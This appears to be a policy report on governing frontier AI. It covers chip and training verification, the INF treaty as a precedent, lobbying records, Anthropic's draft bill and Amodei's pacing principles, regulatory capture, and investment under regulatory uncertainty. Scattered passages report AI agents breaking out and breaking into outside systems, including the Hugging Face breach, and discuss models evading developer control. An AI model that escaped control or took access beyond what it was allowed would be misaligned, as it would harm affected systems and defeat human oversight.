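Checks could begin with the chips. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them, so officials could register each chip at the factory and later check that it was still in its data centre. Satellites can spot large new data centres, and electricity records can help find others. Chips already sold or smuggled would be harder to track, and China is developing its own.

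A stricter limit is much harder to verify, because smaller sites could exceed it sooner and are harder to find. A hidden group of 1,000 chips, each as fast as those in the example for the EU's threshold, would take nearly eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations, but under ten months to reach 10²⁵ and about a month to reach 10²⁴. It might need only one or two megawatts of electricity, which an ordinary industrial building could supply.

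Inspectors also need to know what the chips in a declared data centre are doing. Researchers have proposed that a developer save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with records of the data it used. Inspectors would choose a short stretch of training without warning, rerun it on a machine both sides trusted and check that the result matched the next saved copy. If it did not, the developer had done something it had not declared. The machine would have to be sealed so that inspectors could not take the model away.

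This method suits pretraining, which is one large and fairly regular job. Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because the model spends much of the time attempting tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. A developer could also spread the attempts over many sites. Better verification of pretraining alone might therefore encourage the shift that Kaplan fears.

Much of the necessary technology does not exist in a form that rival states would trust. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call for the United States to speed up work on it now, although they are not sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm. They argue that governments will be unable to choose a careful agreement later unless they prepare the tools first. Britain may be able to help, even without a frontier developer of its own, through the hardware expertise that Narayan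 promised in October to explore.

#### A response to breaches

An agreement needs a way to deal with suspected cheating before anyone can prove it. A suspected state might first have to explain itself, then admit inspectors, and lose access to chips or foreign markets if it refused. The threat of losing chips would work better on most countries than on China, which already faces American export controls. The United States could offer to relax those controls in return for inspections, but that would give a rival more computing power. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line" on the controls, which would leave American negotiators with less to offer.

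Some strategists expect states to enforce limits themselves. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a country close to gaining dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by hacking it or even attacking its data centres. That threat might deter states from breaking the limits, but it could also lead to a war over a data centre that was operating within them. This risk strengthens the case for inspections.

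#### American and Chinese participation

Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants to slow down AI development. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). But both governments have accepted some contact on safety. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House took steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, and they planned a dialogue on AI safety to begin in November.

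A hotline would require little of either side, so it is a sensible first step. It would help if an escaped AI agent attacked Chinese systems and Beijing had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate. But it depends on each government's willingness to admit a failure. Schaefer thought a major security incident could make China restrict open-weight releases, but its conduct over Covid-19 suggested that it would shut other countries out before it shared what had happened.

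### What the 1987 missile treaty can teach

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is an encouraging precedent because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it despite being bitter rivals. In December 1987 they signed the treaty, which required them to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them.

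The United States and the Soviet Union each declared their missiles and bases and let the other's inspectors visit at short notice, so neither had to rely on trust. For 13 years, American inspectors kept watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. METR's staff do a somewhat similar job at Anthropic, but only with the company's consent. A treaty could give foreign inspectors a right to be there.

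The comparison between an AI treaty and a missile treaty fails in several ways, first because models are harder to count. A missile is large, has to be built in a factory and is gone once destroyed. But a model is a file, so a state could delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a few hard drives. An AI treaty would therefore have to control the chips that run models as well as the models themselves. Hospitals, banks and ordinary businesses also use those chips, whereas medium-range nuclear missiles had no civilian use.

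The superpowers also knew what they were giving up, because they had built the missiles and understood their capabilities, and they kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. A limit on superintelligence would make states renounce something that does not yet exist, that private companies would build and whose military value nobody can estimate. Inspectors in a data centre would be close to some of the developer's most valuable commercial secrets.

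An AI agreement would also need a way to settle disputes in weeks, because AI capabilities are advancing quickly. The United States formally accused Russia of breaking the missile treaty in 2014 but did not leave until 2019. The treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal. At the rate AISI measured in April, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would nearly triple in that time.

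The missile treaty also bound only some of the countries that could build the weapons. China was never a member and built many missiles of the kind the treaty banned. The Trump administration gave this as another reason for leaving. An agreement between the United States and China could fail in the same way if a third country acquired enough chips, or if somebody had already published the weights of a model close to the limit.

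## Who lobbies for which approach, and with what effect?

Developers, campaigners, think tanks and the US government try to influence how Britain governs frontier AI. Most of them would gain money or standing from the approach they recommend. Their arguments may still be right, but this self-interest is a reason to compare what each group says with what it has done.

### What each group wants

| Group | What it asks for | What it stands to gain |
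|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compulsory testing, outside evaluators and a speed limit in the US, with export controls on China | Rivals would have to take precautions it already takes, and Chinese competitors would have fewer chips |
| OpenAI | Agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | Assurance that rivals would slow down too |
| Google | Common international testing and an inspectorate, in Demis Hassabis's version | One set of tests instead of many |
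| Meta | Light regulation; it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice | Fewer checks before a launch |
| Microsoft | Help with building data centres, among other things | Faster growth for its cloud business |
| techUK, the technology trade body | Regulation mainly through existing regulators | Lower costs for its members |
| ControlAI | A ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), by law and then by treaty | Its stated purpose, plus donations and a higher profile |
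| PauseAI, a volunteer campaign | An international pause on training more powerful models | The same |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | An independent regulator that can compel access to models | More weight for its research |
| Tony Blair Institute | A narrow law on frontier developers and an independent AISI | Standing with the governments it advises |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Mostly research, with no single law to promote | Demand for that research |
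| Creative industries | Consent and payment when developers train on their work | Licence fees and protected jobs |
| US government | First sight of new models, and no foreign rules aimed at American companies | Security, and a bigger market for American AI |

Trade unions want more than the copyright protections sought by the creative industries. In September 2026 the Trades Union Congress unanimously called for an AI regulator that could audit companies' code and fine them, as Hansen recounts in the left-wing magazine Chartist. It also wanted employers to bargain with unions before introducing AI. The actors' union Equity and the Writers' Guild asked for a legal right to stop developers cloning a performer's face or voice. A similar motion was on the priority list at Labour's conference, but the conference ran out of time for it.

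Campaigners and institutes depend on donors, some of whom have their own interests in AI. The Tony Blair Institute gets most of its money from Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, and some from Amazon and Microsoft, according to *British politicians under scrutiny as many move into AI industry roles* (Bicer, 2026). All three companies sell computing power for AI. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute and is its main funder. GovAI has relied heavily on grants from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. PauseAI relies on donations and volunteers.

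Particle.news' *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Urge Binding Controls on Frontier AI* names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as a backer of ControlAI. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first big funding round, in 2021. Critics emphasise this investment, but it is poor evidence that Anthropic directs ControlAI's campaign, because ControlAI wants to outlaw the technology that Anthropic is trying to build.

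### Meetings with ministers

The Guardian counted at least 639 meetings between British ministers and technology companies or their lobby groups in the two years to October 2025, using the lists of outside meetings that ministers must publish. Groups campaigning for children's safety online attended 75. Google alone had more than 100, and techUK met a minister more than once every eight working days, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *شركات التكنولوجيا... نفوذ سياسي في بريطانيا*.

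A narrower count, in lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, covers only meetings about AI. There were 530 across government between October 2024 and the end of 2025, including 314 at the technology department, where industry participants outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind appeared 37 times, while charities, academics and all other non-industry participants together appeared 28 times. People with ties to ControlAI wrote the post, but its figures come from public returns that anyone can check. Many of the meetings were probably about investment rather than safety.

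Ministers' meetings about data centres show the same imbalance. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption found that ministers discussed data centres with 137 businesses between July 2024 and June 2026, but only two community groups and one trade union. europeanpowell, who advised on the research, points out in *Zoned by the Applicants* that research institutes and the Trades Union Congress met ministers only two working days before the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025.

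The technology department's return (DSIT, 2025) shows that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, met Anthropic, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD about the plan on 6 January, only three days before the institutes' meeting. But officials had consulted at least one company on policy much earlier. They invited Google's AI chief to "sense check" Labour's AI framework a few weeks after the July 2024 election, according to City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close*.

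Kyle met technology companies 28 times in his first six months, about 70% more often than his Conservative predecessor. He defended this as the way to "deliver value for the public". Ministers can't regulate well without talking to the few companies that build frontier models. But Tim Flagg, who runs UKAI, the trade body for Britain's smaller AI companies, said that their voice was "not being heard".

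### What the records leave out

The published returns give little detail about each meeting. The entry for Anthropic on 6 January 2025 gives the purpose as high-level engagement on the objectives of the action plan, and the entries for Microsoft and AMD use the same words. For *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025), Tech.eu obtained more detailed, though partly redacted, documents under freedom of information law. They show that Anthropic and Kyle also discussed energy, the future of the AI summits and his decision to rename AISI, and that the company asked to see the Prime Minister.

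Special advisers, the political appointees who work for ministers, do not have to declare their meetings, so these do not appear in the returns. Varun Chandra, Keir Starmer's business adviser, talked to senior people at Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta between October 2024 and October 2025. The Guardian needed a year of information requests to confirm the meetings, according to Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks*. At least four of them covered changes to regulation. When the Guardian asked about all of Chandra's outside meetings, the Cabinet Office called the request "vexatious".

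The returns also omitted Matt Clifford, the unpaid adviser who led Starmer's AI policy. Ministers can leave out meetings they consider private or political. mySociety's *Opening up government ministers' meetings with lobbyists* (2023) gives the example of Liz Truss, whose department said it held no information about some of her disputed meetings as trade secretary.

Britain's lobbying register covers only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on a client's behalf. Companies and campaign groups can use their own staff to lobby ministers without registering. lgonza found twelve AI organisations that had hired registered consultants, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which had three firms each. The register omits the work of in-house teams, who probably do most of the lobbying for the big developers.

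These gaps also hide lobbying by campaigners. ControlAI has had about one recorded ministerial meeting, but says it has briefed the Prime Minister's office. MPs and peers do not publish lists of the lobbyists they meet, so outsiders know about ControlAI's parliamentary work mainly from its own publicity.

### Jobs, private gatherings and elections

Companies also hire people who recently worked in government. Spotlight on Corruption counted 38 ministers, senior officials and special advisers who took jobs with companies in the AI sector between July 2024 and September 2026. Nine came from the technology department, including officials who had worked on AI policy, according to UA.News' *UK government held 137 business meetings on data centres*.

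The best-known recruit is Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as Prime Minister and now advises Anthropic and Microsoft. The committee that vets former ministers' jobs warned that his role could appear to offer "unfair access and influence". It barred him from lobbying the government for Anthropic, though such a ban doesn't stop a former minister from explaining to his new employer how his old colleagues think. Sunak said he would give his earnings to charity. George Osborne, a former chancellor, leads OpenAI's international expansion.

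Private gatherings leave even less of a record. The King's meeting with developers at Dumfries House in September 2026 led to a set of principles that the companies helped to write. Narayan told Parliament that the meeting was also one of the places where officials worked to keep AISI's access to new models, so the government was lobbying the companies there. The Royal Household falls outside the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders cannot use the Act to request its notes. IBTimes UK reported that Burnham has also spoken to Dario Amodei and Hassabis about what governments should do, but gave no details.

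In the United States, companies can also spend heavily on elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which backs congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules. Public First's main opponent, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million on candidates who favour lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was an early donor to Leading the Future, and in November he co-signed OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence.

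Meta put $65 million into the midterm elections but then took back $25 million. The Democrats, who mostly want stronger rules, won both houses of Congress. Nobody has shown that spending by either side of the AI regulation debate decided the result, but members of the new Congress know that both sides can pay for campaigns against them.

### ControlAI, from a pledge to a bill

ControlAI had no political connections when it began contacting British parliamentarians in late 2024. About three of its staff briefed politicians one at a time on the risk that superintelligence could cause human extinction, then asked each to sign a short statement.

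By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 politicians had signed. About half of those who met the group and did not already support it signed. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza estimates that these produced only five to ten signatures.

Of the 125 parliamentarians, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures, leaving 93 at Westminster, or roughly one in sixteen MPs and peers. lgonza compared the campaign with eight others and judged it among the fastest. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, has won over about 45 parliamentarians a year, against about 94 for ControlAI, but Zero Hour asks them to back a particular bill. The writers belong to a group that ControlAI staff founded. They let ControlAI comment on a draft, and they recommend that donors give it more money. They disclose all of this, and ControlAI supplied some of their figures.

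The statement the politicians signed was also milder than what ControlAI wants. It says that superintelligent AI would threaten national and global security, and calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which Labour had already promised. It does not mention a ban, so a signature is weak evidence of support for one.

ControlAI drafted a complete bill for that law with help from parliamentary lawyers and presented it to Downing Street, according to its *Campaign Statement*. Its website invited any parliamentarian who wanted to introduce the bill to get in touch. Backbench MPs have small staffs and no government lawyers, so a finished text from an outside group saves them months of work.

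The first result was the March 2026 "kill switch" amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (the CSR Bill). Alex Sobel worked on the amendment with the group and then put it forward. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says that it could have created the first legal definition of superintelligence anywhere. Ministers refused to adopt the amendment. In June Lord Browne, a former defence secretary whom ControlAI lists as an adviser, called for a domestic ban followed by a global one in a commentary for the think tank RUSI.

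Sobel then introduced the bill to ban ASI on 8 September, a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach. TIME reported that ControlAI "wrote the U.K. bill and consulted on the U.S. one", meaning the ban proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. In *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*, sayerji (2026) complains that neither sponsor's press material disclosed who drafted the text. The newsletter is hostile and has since corrected its account of the American bill. ControlAI's role was public, since Sobel thanked the group in the Commons and it has published its draft. But Parliament's page for the bill does not mention ControlAI, and no rule requires it to.

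By October, more than 70 MPs and peers had urged Burnham to back a ban and an international agreement, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026). This is a much firmer commitment than the original statement, though fewer people have made it. ControlAI's briefings had prepared politicians for the summer's break-ins, which then made its warnings easier to believe. It is impossible to say how many of these politicians would have signed without both the briefings and the break-ins.

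The campaign has put superintelligence on Parliament's agenda through two Lords debates and the bill, but it has not changed the government's position on a ban.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Like ControlAI, Anthropic wrote a bill for legislators, but it has more money and much better access. In the autumn of 2026 its staff showed a few congressional offices a draft federal law on frontier AI. Politico obtained the text and published it on 16 October.

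Anthropic's draft bill would have required developers to write safety frameworks, publish a report on each new model, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators would register with the department and assess developers periodically. Developers could choose and pay their evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

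The draft bill would give the government only narrow power to act on that warning. Officials could seek to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to issue the order, and no other agency could suspend a model. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

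Safety advocates had expected a better bill from Anthropic, which often warns about catastrophe. thezvi collected their reactions to the draft in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, thought passing the bill would leave Americans less protected than they already were. State courts can now order a company to stop doing something dangerous, and the draft seemed to remove that power for AI models. Federal judges would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, but would not have to consider the harm of refusing one.

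Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, cited Anthropic's own policy framework against the company. In the framework, published in June, Anthropic said Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules met or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. The federal draft did not meet them, so by that standard it should have left state law alone.

Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, was more favourable, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered. He thought its rules on evaluators' access were better than the FRONTIER Act's, but that it was weaker on emergency shutdowns and on officials' power to write detailed rules. He also objected that evaluators would need no government licence, because he expected them to compete to be lenient, as under Illinois's law.

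Bullock suggested that some of the weakness might have an innocent explanation, since a company that distrusted the White House might want a judge to approve any shutdown. Anthropic had reason for distrust after June's export-control order, which kept its best models suspended for nearly three weeks. But a rule written to restrain one president would also restrain his successors. The FRONTIER Act addresses the same worry by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend a model first and giving the developer a quick hearing afterwards. Suspending first is better if a model really might escape within days.

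Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied on 18 October. According to the Russian report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), he accepted that the wording on state law was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. His full statement, which appears in thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, is firmer on some points than on others:

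| Criticism | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|
| The draft overrides too much state law | Rewrite it, so that states clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down |
| Developers could shop for a lenient evaluator | Propose requirements for evaluators and look at ways to prevent this |
| The threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is too high | Re-evaluate it, without promising a lower one |
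| The government needs a judge's permission to act | Keep talking; Cimino defended a role for the courts |
| The draft ignores the summer's incidents | Look at stricter incident reporting, and later at ways to adjust the pace of development |

Cimino also pointed out that the draft already let a court halt a model's internal use and required developers to report any model that broke out and gained access to outside systems. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the Hugging Face breach. But the breach killed nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so officials could have stopped the model only by showing that much greater harm was imminent.

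Cimino said the draft left out things Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to write into a bill. thezvi accepted that nobody circulates a bill containing everything they want, but thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic was still offering this one as a template in September. To thezvi, this suggested that the company was roughly content with an unacceptable compromise.

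### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei called for much more in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists the essay's five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model. Every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. A speed limit would prevent AI from building its successors without people. The government would also moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

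For the last of these, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and developers could not train or deploy a model beyond one until their safety measures had improved to match. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gives no figures but suggests CAISSI, the American testing centre, as the agency. CAISSI would first need substantial rebuilding after its troubles this year.

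| Question | Anthropic's draft bill | Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|
| When could the government stop a model? | With a judge's order, if there is an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage | If it poses "an unacceptable risk to the public", after a defined administrative process |
| Who would test models? | Registered evaluators that the developer chooses and pays | Government agencies or organisations they license |
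| What happens to state law? | Federal law overrides it on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Federal law is mainly a minimum, and states can go further in most areas |
| Would anything slow development? | No | A waiting period before a new model helps to build the next, and capability thresholds |

Amodei's essay answers most of the objections to the draft. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with its passages on state law and on liability, where Amodei argues that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from being sued. But an essay commits Anthropic to less than a bill does. "Unacceptable risk" is still undefined and could mean almost anything, and Anthropic has not published a new draft. The next text its lobbyists produce will be better evidence of what the company wants than the essay or the draft.

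thezvi also doubted that compulsory risk reports would achieve much by themselves, because a company can write one document to satisfy the law and rely on another internally. Anthropic already keeps a separate framework for complying with California's SB 53 alongside its own safety policy.

Others rejected the whole approach. Casar replied that "laws are better" than blog posts and that AI too powerful for people to control should be illegal, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, had made the same objection to Amodei's first essay on pacing, arguing in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the danger superintelligence would eventually pose. The dispute is over whether extra time would make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks it could. If Miotti is right that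 nobody could control such a system, more time would help only if governments used it to agree a ban.

### Do large developers want rules that shut out rivals?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. Companies can bring this about by getting rules weakened, or by supporting rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves. Opponents of AI regulation usually accuse the big developers of the second. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, made this charge against Amodei's essay, arguing that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and then use them to keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

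The economics behind this are sound. Suppose complying with a law costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but 2% for one that brings in $500 million. A large company might therefore welcome a law that costs it money if the law costs its smaller rivals proportionately more.

Anthropic has mostly asked for rules that exempt small firms, whereas a company following that strategy would want them covered. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and have either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. Anthropic also supported the laws in New York and Illinois and California's SB 53, which The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's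 AI law* describes as aiming to spare smaller providers. The framework's computing threshold is a tenth of the one in California's law, and most Claude models released in 2026 fall below California's threshold, so Anthropic was asking for rules that could cover more of its own products.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, complained in October that the lower threshold would hit much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups. That would be true of a threshold based on computing power alone. His complaint is much less convincing if the size tests stay, because they would exempt a start-up with little revenue and a modest research budget.

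The other large developers have mostly opposed binding rules. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill limited to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the governor vetoed it. Because the bill spared small rivals, the large developers would have had little reason to like it even if they had wanted a law to keep those rivals out. But their opposition fits a simpler explanation, that companies dislike rules that cost them money. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill before concluding that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later, although a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws would have saved Anthropic money, Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

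The accusation is stronger on China. Amodei wants to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, block its remote access to data centres and crack down on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs. There are serious security arguments for these measures, but they would also hold back the companies whose cheap open-weight models compete with Anthropic's, at a time when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on Nasdaq.

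A speed limit could also help whichever developer is ahead when it takes effect. But Anthropic has already imposed one on itself and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, even though American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. A company interested only in keeping its lead would have waited for the law. However, Amodei presents these steps as experiments, and Anthropic can drop them.

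The evidence therefore supports the first kind of capture better than the second, since developers have more often tried to soften rules than to use them against start-ups. Anthropic's draft also fits that pattern, with its hand-picked evaluators and high threshold for a shutdown. A law that lets OpenAI choose its own inspector is a greater risk to Britain than one that protects OpenAI from small competitors.

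### Access is not the same as influence

Meeting records show who got a hearing, but not what changed as a result. Since the 2024 European elections, two environmental groups have had more meetings in Brussels than any company. WWF had 431 and Transport & Environment had 410, while Google had 302. Yet the groups largely failed to stop the EU from weakening its green rules, according to Dagens PS's *Google fick 302 möten i Bryssel*. The groups mostly met politicians who already agreed with them, while the American companies met members from across the parliament.

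British copyright policy shows the same pattern. Technology companies had three times as much access to ministers as groups defending creators' copyright, and may have shaped the government's December 2024 proposal to let developers train on published work unless the owner opted out. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators, said the proposal looked like the technology companies' wish list. But ministers backed away from it after protests by artists including Paul McCartney and Elton John.

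The clearest British case of companies getting what they wanted concerns competition rather than AI safety. In January 2025 the government removed Marcus Bokkerink as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, which was about to gain a larger role in regulating big technology companies. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, later said that businesses, "especially in tech", had constantly complained about the regulator and that this had changed since she "got rid" of him. Her own account of why companies were happier is much better evidence than a diary entry. Kyle's offer to "advocate" for Amazon with the same regulator is weaker evidence. The regulator later dropped its investigation, but nobody has shown that he caused it to do so.

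The strongest evidence of outside influence on UK frontier AI policy concerns the US government. Ministers delayed the bill that Labour had promised because they wanted to align with the new US administration. There is no comparable evidence that a developer persuaded them to drop it. Developers had little need to, since ministers already wanted American investment and feared losing access to American models.

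A single developer may have more influence in Congress. In October Newsquawk carried a report from the political news site Punchbowl that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The sources were anonymous, and it is unclear from the report whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill.

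Parliamentary committees have been less deferential. The Commons business committee heard the developers' assurances and still recommended a regulator that could block their models.

Ministers changed their position most on the CSR Bill. In October, after months of resisting amendments on AI, they added a clause on AI agents. Campaigners and peers had been asking for a similar measure throughout, but by then four developers had also disclosed break-ins by their agents, so lobbying may not have been the only cause.

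## How does regulatory uncertainty affect firms?

Firms lobby over AI rules partly because they often have to invest before they know what the rules will be. Since July 2024, British ministers have promised binding rules for frontier developers, let the plan lapse, refused to extend the CSR Bill to developers, and then tabled a clause that could apply to some of them after an incident. A company that planned around any of these positions would soon have had to revise its plans.

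Regulatory uncertainty is different from strictness. A company can plan for a strict rule it knows about in advance by redesigning a product, raising prices or choosing another market. For example, New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents is demanding, but developers know it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and can prepare their staff.

The chip designer Nvidia has faced both strict export rules and sudden changes to them. In 2023 the United States tightened its limits on the chips that companies could sell to China, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, that complied. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders. In July the government said it would grant licences. Nvidia lost sales because of the 2023 limits but could design a product to fit them, whereas it had no time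 to prepare for the 2025 change.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a company is considering an AI project that costs £100m. The project will be worth £160m if the government chooses light rules and £60m if it chooses strict ones, and the two are equally likely. If the company invests now, its expected gain is:

½ × £160m + ½ × £60m − £100m = £10m

If it waits a year for the government to decide, it can invest only if the rules are light. Money that arrives in a year is worth less than money today, so at a discount rate of 10% the company divides the result by 1.1:

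½ × (£160m − £100m) ÷ 1.1 ≈ £27m

Waiting is worth £17m more than investing now, because the company avoids the £40m it would lose under strict rules. Economists call this the option value of waiting. It comes from uncertainty about the rules, not their average strictness. If the government had settled on middling rules that made the project worth £110m, the company would still gain £10m by investing now but only £9m by waiting, so it would invest at once.

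The option to wait is also worth more when a company can recover less of its investment. If the company could sell the equipment for £90m instead of £60m after strict rules arrived, it would gain £25m by investing now, almost as much as by waiting.

Competition can reverse the answer. Suppose rivals go ahead during the year and win customers, so that a late project is worth only £120m under light rules:

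½ × (£120m − £100m) ÷ 1.1 ≈ £9m

Investing now, for £10m, is then slightly better, even though the rules are as uncertain as before.

Most businesses that use AI can wait. An accountancy firm that holds off for a year can then buy a better model, and few of its clients will leave in the meantime. It can also rent a model by the month, which is much easier to reverse than rebuilding a department around one.

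A frontier developer that waits a year may lose its customers to rivals. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if its models did not help build their successors. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months.

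Much of this spending is hard to reverse. Anthropic could not cancel most of its roughly $450 billion of cloud computing agreements, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. In theory, unclear rules should make a company hesitate to sign such contracts. But once it has signed, waiting no longer saves the money, and it needs to keep launching and selling models to pay for the computing. Developers may therefore keep building models quickly even if uncertainty worries them a great deal.

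### Evidence on investment

Economists have mostly tested this theory on policy in general. In *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, Gulen and Ion (2016) compared companies' capital spending with an index based partly on how often newspapers mentioned economic uncertainty. According to Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017), a doubling of the index was associated with an average fall of about 8.7% in quarterly investment rates. For a company that normally invests £10m in a quarter, that would mean investing about £9.1m.

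Uncertainty reduced investment more at firms whose investments were hard to reverse, as the theory predicts, and at firms that relied on government spending. The effect grew over the first four or five quarters and could last for up to eight. Once the uncertainty was resolved, firms invested more to catch up, so some of the investment had only been delayed.

These figures do not prove that uncertainty caused the whole fall. Policy is often most uncertain in a recession, when firms would cut back anyway, and the index nearly tripled during the 2008 financial crisis. Huseyin Gulen estimated that uncertainty might account for almost a third of the fall in investment over that period.

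Jirasavetakul and Spilimbergo, in *Economic Policy Uncertainty in Turkey*, compared sectors to separate the effects of uncertainty from those of a recession. They found that uncertainty had a larger effect on growth and investment in sectors where investment is hard to reverse. A recession that hit all sectors equally could not explain this difference. Their method is better at separating the two effects, though a recession may itself be harder on industries with expensive factories.

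Lower investment is not always a loss. *The Impact of Country Level Investor Protection on Economic Policy Uncertainty*, which covers 44,610 firms in 28 countries, found that the reduction came mainly from firms that had been investing too much.

Companies closely tied to AI have kept spending even though governments have not settled the rules. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) found that firms whose shares were more exposed to AI in September 2025 increased their capital spending faster over the next three quarters. It found no link between exposure and research spending after allowing for industry and other differences between firms. The faster growth in capital spending is consistent with an AI race, but it cannot show how much the same firms would have spent if the rules had been clear.

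### Evidence from share prices

Share prices respond to news within days, so researchers can compare how companies' shares moved around an announcement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, Kris Shen (2025) sorted American companies into five groups by how much their managers and analysts talked about AI on conference calls. In the ten days after President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, shares in the group that talked about AI most did 1.84% worse than shares in the group that talked about it least, after allowing for movements in the whole market.

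After Biden's order, the most exposed firms did worse than others, and the gap shrank when Kris Shen left out large firms. After the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the most exposed firms did 1.49% better, and that gap shrank when small firms were left out. Investors seem to have expected regulation to fall mainly on large companies and the new technology to help small ones. But the order gave companies some information about what the government wanted as well as creating uncertainty about what would follow, so investors may have been reacting to its contents rather than to the uncertainty.

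Regulation can also raise a company's value. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, found that around the time the EU proposed the AI Act in April 2021, share returns were higher for firms that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster hiring of AI staff. The effect was stronger for firms with experience of complying with similar rules, and neither size nor lobbying explained it. Investors apparently thought these firms would cope with the Act better than their competitors.

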